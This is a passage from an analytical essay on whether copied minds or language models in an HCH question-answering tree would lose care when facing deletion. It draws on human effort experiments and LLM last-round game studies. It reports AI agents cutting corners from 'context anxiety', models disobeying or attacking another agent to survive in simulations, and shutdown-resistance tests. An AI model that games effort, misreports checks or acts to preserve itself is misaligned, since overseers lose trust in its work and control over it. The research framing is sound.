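These students could see what happened to their work, whereas the copy can't see whether anyone reads its answer. Ignoring the sheets also discouraged the students nearly as much as shredding them did, so they may have cared more about someone noticing their work than about what became of it.

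Ariely and colleagues later examined the surviving sheets and found no cheating, even among students who knew that the experimenter would not look. Those students did a quarter less work but faked none of it, which fits the prediction that carelessness is more likely than lying. But they could stop whenever they liked, so they had no need to fake anything. A copy would be in a similar position if it could say "I stopped here" instead of answering.

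The number of sheets measures persistence more than care. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, measured both in 2,471 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for small payments. The workers, who did not know they were in an experiment, marked about 90 cells in each medical image. They could take the job only once but could label several images, earning 10 cents for the first and gradually less for later ones. Some were told that they were helping cancer researchers find tumor cells. Others were given no purpose, and the rest were given no purpose and told that nobody would record their work.

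| What workers heard | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within 5 pixels | Cells marked within 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helps cancer research | 81% | 46% | 93% | 68% |
| No purpose | 76% | 37% | 90% | 65% |
| No purpose, and nobody will record it | 72% | 34% | 88% | 61% |

Telling workers that the task had a good purpose made them do more work, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. Workers who were warned that nobody would record their work labelled about as many images as workers who heard no purpose, but marked them less precisely. When Chandler and Kapelner compared individual images and allowed for the worker's country, the warned group's precision at two pixels was 7 percentage points lower. The true effect may be larger, because the least careful workers may have left after the warning.

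This is also the best available evidence on professional habit. Workers who knew that their marks would disappear still placed 88 percent of them within five pixels, only a slightly smaller share than the other workers did. They were anonymous and had no reason to expect more work from the same employer. Fear of a penalty for bad work may explain some of this care, although that fear makes little sense when nobody records the work. The task was also easy, at about five minutes per image, so habit might not be enough to keep a copy careful through hours of difficult reasoning.

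### Why a shared goal is not enough

An optimist could object that copies of one person need no incentives. Economists mostly attribute waste in organisations to people wanting different things. Workers want an easy day, managers want credit for other people's ideas, and each department wants a larger budget. Many of these problems would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing, as the members of a tree of identical copies seem to.

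But identical people can want different things when each wants something for himself. Every copy of Hugh likes its own rest. The copies may agree completely that the final answer should be right, yet each may prefer that another copy do the tiring part, because the cost of effort, c, falls on whichever copy does the work. Members of a group with a common pot have the same problem.

The problem would go away if each copy cared as much about the others' rest as about its own, because it would then not want to leave the work to them. Few people are that impartial towards their colleagues, and it isn't obvious that being copied would make Hugh that impartial.

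Copies would also inherit habits that Hugh acquired when he still had incentives. Someone who has spent years defending his work against critics may overlook evidence against his own answer, even when he and the asker want exactly the same thing.

### Carelessness in a tree of 121 copies

The effect of occasional carelessness depends on whether the copies are careless together. Suppose each copy asks three sub-questions and the tree has four levels below the top. The tree then contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 copies. If each copy is careless 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that none is careless is 0.95^121, or about 0.2 percent. If the copies are always all careless or all careful, the chance is 95 percent.

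Perfect correlation therefore looks like good news, but it makes checking useless. Suppose the machine puts each of the 121 questions, all with yes-or-no answers, to several copies and takes the majority. Careful copies are always right and careless ones always wrong. The chance that every majority is right is then:

| Copies per question | Independent carelessness | All copies careless together | Copies with the same question careless together |
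|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 41% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 87% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 98% | 95% | 0.2% |

With seven copies per question, carelessness does less harm when the copies' lapses are independent than when they are perfectly correlated. The last column is the worst case, and it is quite plausible. If the machine starts several copies from the same recording of Hugh and gives them the same dull question, they may all get bored at the same point, while copies with other questions stay alert. Asking the question again in different words, or starting from recordings of Hugh on different days, could make the lapses more independent.

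Repetition doesn't help if the carelessness comes from Hugh's character. That risk may also be higher than five percent. In Gächter and Falk's experiment, 11 of 25 workers chose the minimum effort in the last round, although their incentives differed from a copy's. The designer can reduce the risk by choosing the original well, but even a person who has done good work in many last periods has never faced deletion.

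### What a designer could change

A designer could pay Hugh for his copies' right answers. This resembles deferred pay, except that Hugh collects it instead of the copy. In the example with an hour of work, the copy needed another 20 minutes' worth of benefit to make being careful worthwhile. If it cares half as much about Hugh's rewards as about its own rest, and being careful makes a right answer 40 percentage points more likely, a reward that Hugh values at 100 minutes would be just enough. The reward gives no incentive to a copy that doesn't care about Hugh, and it might provoke one that resents him.

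Rewards also require someone who can recognise a right answer, which is difficult when the question is hard enough to need a tree of copies. If the designer rewards answers that merely look right, deception again benefits the copy itself. A reward meant to prevent carelessness could then cause lying, which would otherwise have been the less likely of the two problems.

Checks can motivate people even without a reward. The MIT students did a third more sheets when the experimenter looked at their work, though nothing else depended on it. Ariely and colleagues suggest that much depends on how people perceive the checking, though they also mention the view that close supervision undermines people's own motivation. A copy might welcome a reader who is interested in its reasoning but resent one who seems to be looking for faults.

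Repeating questions as a check has a further cost, because each answer matters less. Suppose three copies answer a question and the other two are each right 90 percent of the time, independently. The third copy's answer decides the majority only when the other two disagree, which happens 18 percent of the time. An hour of care that was worth 40 minutes to it is now worth about 7. (A copy that treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will do has more reason to work.)

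The designer could also include questions with known answers as tests. Hanson expects ems in unusual situations to suspect they are in a simulation, and therefore to be especially loyal and reliable. But this depends on whether they have something to lose, such as their own future or the reputation of their fellow copies. A copy that expects deletion whether it passes or fails has no such reason to worry about a test.

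A real chance of continuing would give the copy something to lose, much as a random ending does in a repeated game. Fitch describes a plumber from Hanson's book who makes a hundred copies of himself for a day's work, and the copy with the most constructive day continues as the plumber. Suppose one copy in a tree of 121 continues, and a right answer gives each copy a 1 in 121 chance of being the one that does. With the same numbers as before, that chance makes up the missing 20 minutes if the copy values continuing at about 100 hours of rest, and most people would surely value it at far more.

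Offering a chance to survive is also dangerous, because a copy that badly wants to survive has a strong reason to make its answer look good and other copies look worse. Copies that were meant to help each other would become rivals. The chance must also be real. A false promise would deceive the copy, and it would stop working once Hugh found out, because later copies would remember it.

Letting every copy continue at a slower speed would avoid the rivalry. Hanson tells Fitch that people object much less when a spur retires to a slower existence than when it ends. Slow retirement need not cost much. In a Slate Star Codex example, running an em for a year costs $100 at normal speed and 10 cents at a thousandth of that speed. Guaranteed retirement might reduce resentment, but it gives a copy no reason to work harder, because the copy gets the same retirement after a bad answer. Hanson also expects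 ems to resent slow retirement as a loss of status.

Shorter questions make effort easier to sustain. On Mechanical Turk, precision was about 2 percentage points lower on a worker's sixth to tenth images than on the first five, and 14 points lower after the tenth. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Chandler and Kapelner suspect that people who labelled very many images were rushing from the start. Hanson cites an estimate that mental performance falls by 0.1 percent per minute of work, or about 6 percent in an hour. A machine could start every copy from a recording of Hugh after a good night's sleep and stop each copy before it tires.

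But shorter questions usually mean more of them. A fifth level below the top would increase the tree from 121 copies to 364. If lapses are independent and nobody checks the answers, the rate of carelessness would have to fall from 5 percent to 1.7 percent to keep the chance of a faultless tree the same. Smaller pieces also make it harder to see what the work is for, which is why Ariely and colleagues question breaking jobs into components. The designer could send an explanation of the purpose down the tree with every question, but each copy would use some of its short working time to read it.

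## What language models do in last rounds

Anyone who built a working version of HCH would most likely use language models in place of copied people. Because these models are trained to predict human writing, they may have learned the human tendency to cooperate less when a game is about to end. If so, a tree of models could become less careful in the same way as a tree of copied people.

### Three patterns in round ten

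*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. Its analysis of last rounds covers 7,668 ten-round games of cooperation, mainly prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games. The payoffs in the standard prisoner's dilemma were R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0 points. Affonso told the models the number of rounds and which round they were in. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of games in which they cooperated.

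| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

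Affonso distinguishes three types of language model. Terminal cooperators, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, cooperate in more than half of final rounds. Strategic exploiters cooperate more than half the time in round nine but less than a tenth of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro is one, and it plays much like the selfish Ann in the 1982 reputation model. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperate less than a fifth of the time in every round.

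Three of the eight models in the table fit none of these definitions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost entirely stopped cooperating in round ten, but they had cooperated in fewer than half of the ninth rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round ten as in round nine.

Opus 4.6's 57 percent cooperation rate in round ten probably understates how often it returned cooperation. Apart from GPT-5 Nano, the models in the table played only against simple programs, including one that always defected. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after one defected. If it did the same in round ten, about 59 percent of its opponents must have cooperated in round nine. Most of its final defections would then be retaliation, and it would have returned cooperation nearly every time. In Tilburg, only 21 percent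 of human second movers returned cooperation in the last round.

With 72 games, the margin of error for Opus 4.6 is wide, about 11 percentage points either way. But chance cannot explain the gap between it and Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated in none of its 61 final rounds.

The reasons for the models' differences are less clear. The Claude models' written reasons refer to fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten, and Affonso suggests that they may value cooperation for its own sake. The Gemini 3 models' written reasons refer to trust and reputation until round nine and then switch to words such as "defect". But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. Affonso also cautions that the cooperative models may simply tend not to apply backward induction to such decisions.

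This doubt matters less in round ten, because defecting there requires no backward induction. A researcher could test it by asking the model after the game which choice would have earned more in the last round. A correct answer would at least rule out ignorance as the reason the model cooperated.

The answer matters for HCH. A model that does not respond to the ending would do no worse in a last round, but its successor might respond to it. Cooperation has already varied widely between versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the overall rate fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3. The overall rate is also a poor guide to the last round, since Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56 percent of all rounds. A designer would therefore have to test last rounds separately for each new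 version.

### Smaller models and shorter futures

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, June 2026) gives an example of a model that seems not to take the end of the game into account. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family played a ten-round public-goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

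That model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. But when Teo told it that a round was the last, it kept giving its usual amount at every randomness setting except one. Teo treats the exception as noise. The smaller models gave about the same in both types of game.

The models also failed to reproduce the gradual human decline. People in the experiment Teo used for comparison gave 0.91 tokens less with each round, while average contributions rose slightly for models of every size. This is surprising because the largest model was a conditional cooperator. When Teo asked how much it would give for various average contributions by the others, it raised its own contribution by about half a token or more for each extra token in that average, as many people do. Teo concludes that such models retrieve a response suited to the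 general kind of game and do not work out what to do in each round.

Teo suggests that larger models may be capable of backward induction, which would explain why some of Affonso's models defected at the end. But greater size or skill cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 is also large and capable, and its cooperation did not drop.

An earlier experiment shortened the expected length of the game without announcing a last round. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (September 2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the same payoffs as Affonso's standard game and told the models the chance that the game would end after each round. With these payoffs, selfish players can sustain cooperation only if the game has at least a 50 percent chance of continuing after each round. The first two tournaments in the table meet that condition,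 but the third does not.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as the theory predicts for a selfish player. In the third tournament, nearly all of its written reasons mentioned how soon the game might end. GPT-4o mini seems to have cooperated more when fewer future rounds were expected, but this may be because the short games lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of moves were opening moves, when a player has nothing to retaliate against. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and GPT-4o mini made 194 decisions in the third before other players displaced it.

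They had also instructed every model to maximise its total score, so a model that defected was doing what its user asked. In an HCH tree, the instruction would be to answer a question well, and the same obedience would favour careful work.

### Games whose ending the model misreads

Small differences in wording can change what a model does at the end of a game. In June 2025, Zheng, Zhou and Wang repeated Dal Bó's human experiment with six models (*Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, 2025). They described a single-round game either as lasting one round or as continuing after each round with a probability of zero. Dal Bó's human players cooperated about 10 percent of the time under both descriptions. The models cooperated 16 percent of the time under the first and 33 percent under the second.

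Claude 3.5 accounts for much of this difference. It cooperated 37.5 percent of the time when the game had one round and every time when the chance of continuing was zero. The mention of continuing may have been enough to prompt cooperation. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, rarely cooperated in either version.

Language models may treat every round as the last. *SODE*, a May 2026 study of AI agents, found that they often calculate the payoffs of a single turn and defect, although cooperating would earn them more over the whole game. A low cooperation rate in the last round is therefore evidence of an end-game effect only if the model cooperated more in earlier rounds.

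An experimenter can also fail to tell the model when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own study of seven models, first posted in March 2026. The original version described a prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length with a known maximum, and compared the models' play with the prediction from backward induction. But every game lasted 15 rounds, and the models saw only the current round number, so they could not know that round 15 was the last. Their cooperation in that round is therefore no evidence of how models behave in a round they know is the last.

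A second mistake produced a decline that looked like an end-game effect. The experimenters limited the length of each response, and one model, Kimi K2, often used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. Their software recorded each empty answer as a defection, which happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 choices. The recorded cooperation rate for all models fell to 76 percent, but among real answers it stayed between 89 and 95 percent through round 15.

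Neither mistake can explain why Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in Affonso's experiment, because Affonso gave the number of rounds and excluded unreadable answers, which were less than 1 percent of the total.

### Careful work near the end of the available space

These games do not test how carefully a model works, because choosing to cooperate takes no more effort than choosing to defect. They reveal little about honesty either. Affonso's 38 games include one about cheap talk, but the analysis of last rounds covers only games of cooperation.

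The closest evidence on effort comes from long programming tasks. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a September 2025 post by Cognition, reports that in the company's programming agent, Devin, the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it judged that its window was nearly full, even if it had plenty of room left. Cognition calls this "context anxiety". Its engineers largely prevented it by giving the model a window of a million tokens (short pieces of text) but letting it use only 200,000.

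This resembles a worker who stops trying on the last day, but the model may instead have been responding to limited space, much as a student with five minutes left in an exam writes a shorter answer even if she cares about the result as much as ever. The model also wrote more notes for its user and for its own later use as the window filled up, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to what came next. Cognition's account is a company's observation, not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

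Later work supports the idea that the models misjudge how many tokens they need. *Lost in Context* (July 2026) found that models showing context anxiety overestimated the number of tokens a problem would take by about 24 percent, while other models underestimated it by 19 percent. The anxious models often gave up before making a real attempt.

Newer models still act as if they had less space than they do. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (November 2026) let models choose when to replace earlier text with a summary to free up space in the context window. Kimi K3 first did so when the window was 29 percent full. When instructed to consider it only at 85 percent, it first did so at about 84 percent. At larger window sizes, Kimi and DeepSeek models without the instruction scored about 8 points below a baseline in which other software managed the window.

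A copy might also hurry if its hour were running out, but a longer time limit would prevent that. Premise 1 concerns a copy that has enough time and no reason to use it.

### Models told that they are about to end

Some researchers have told models that they will be shut down, but have mostly measured whether the models object. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026) includes prompts such as a request to say goodbye before the power goes off. The grading covers whether the model resists, for example by pleading or asking for a backup, but not the quality of any work.

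*Existential Indifference* (June 2026) analysed 100 replies by Claude Opus 4.7 to a prompt about its termination. Claude questioned the premise, and in some replies it pointed out that it does not persist between conversations anyway. This objection has some merit, because a model often answers a single question from someone it will never deal with again, and it remembers nothing afterwards unless its developer has provided a memory. If its developers rewarded good answers one at a time, the care it takes may never have depended on expecting another interaction.

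*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (August 2025) tested whether models kept to a task when their survival was at risk. In its simulation, agents needed energy to stay alive, and several models became much less likely to carry out their instructions when doing so was dangerous. In a separate test with two agents and too little energy, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 percent of trials, but in only 17 percent when the prompt described the situation as a game. The percentages suggest as few as six trials per condition. These agents could save themselves by disobeying, a motive that a copy lacks if it will be deleted whatever it answers.

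As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment on whether a model answers less carefully or less honestly when it learns that it will end after answering. There also seem to be no last-round results for models released since mid-2026.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give a model the same hard questions with the same length limit, and randomly vary whether it is told that it will be deleted after answering, told that more questions will follow, or told nothing about the future. They could then compare how often it answers correctly and how often it reports checks it never made. They would need several wordings of each message, because Claude 3.5 reacted differently to two descriptions of the same game. They would also need to find out whether the model believed the message, because a model that doubts it, as Opus 4.7 did, may work as carefully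 as usual only because of that doubt.
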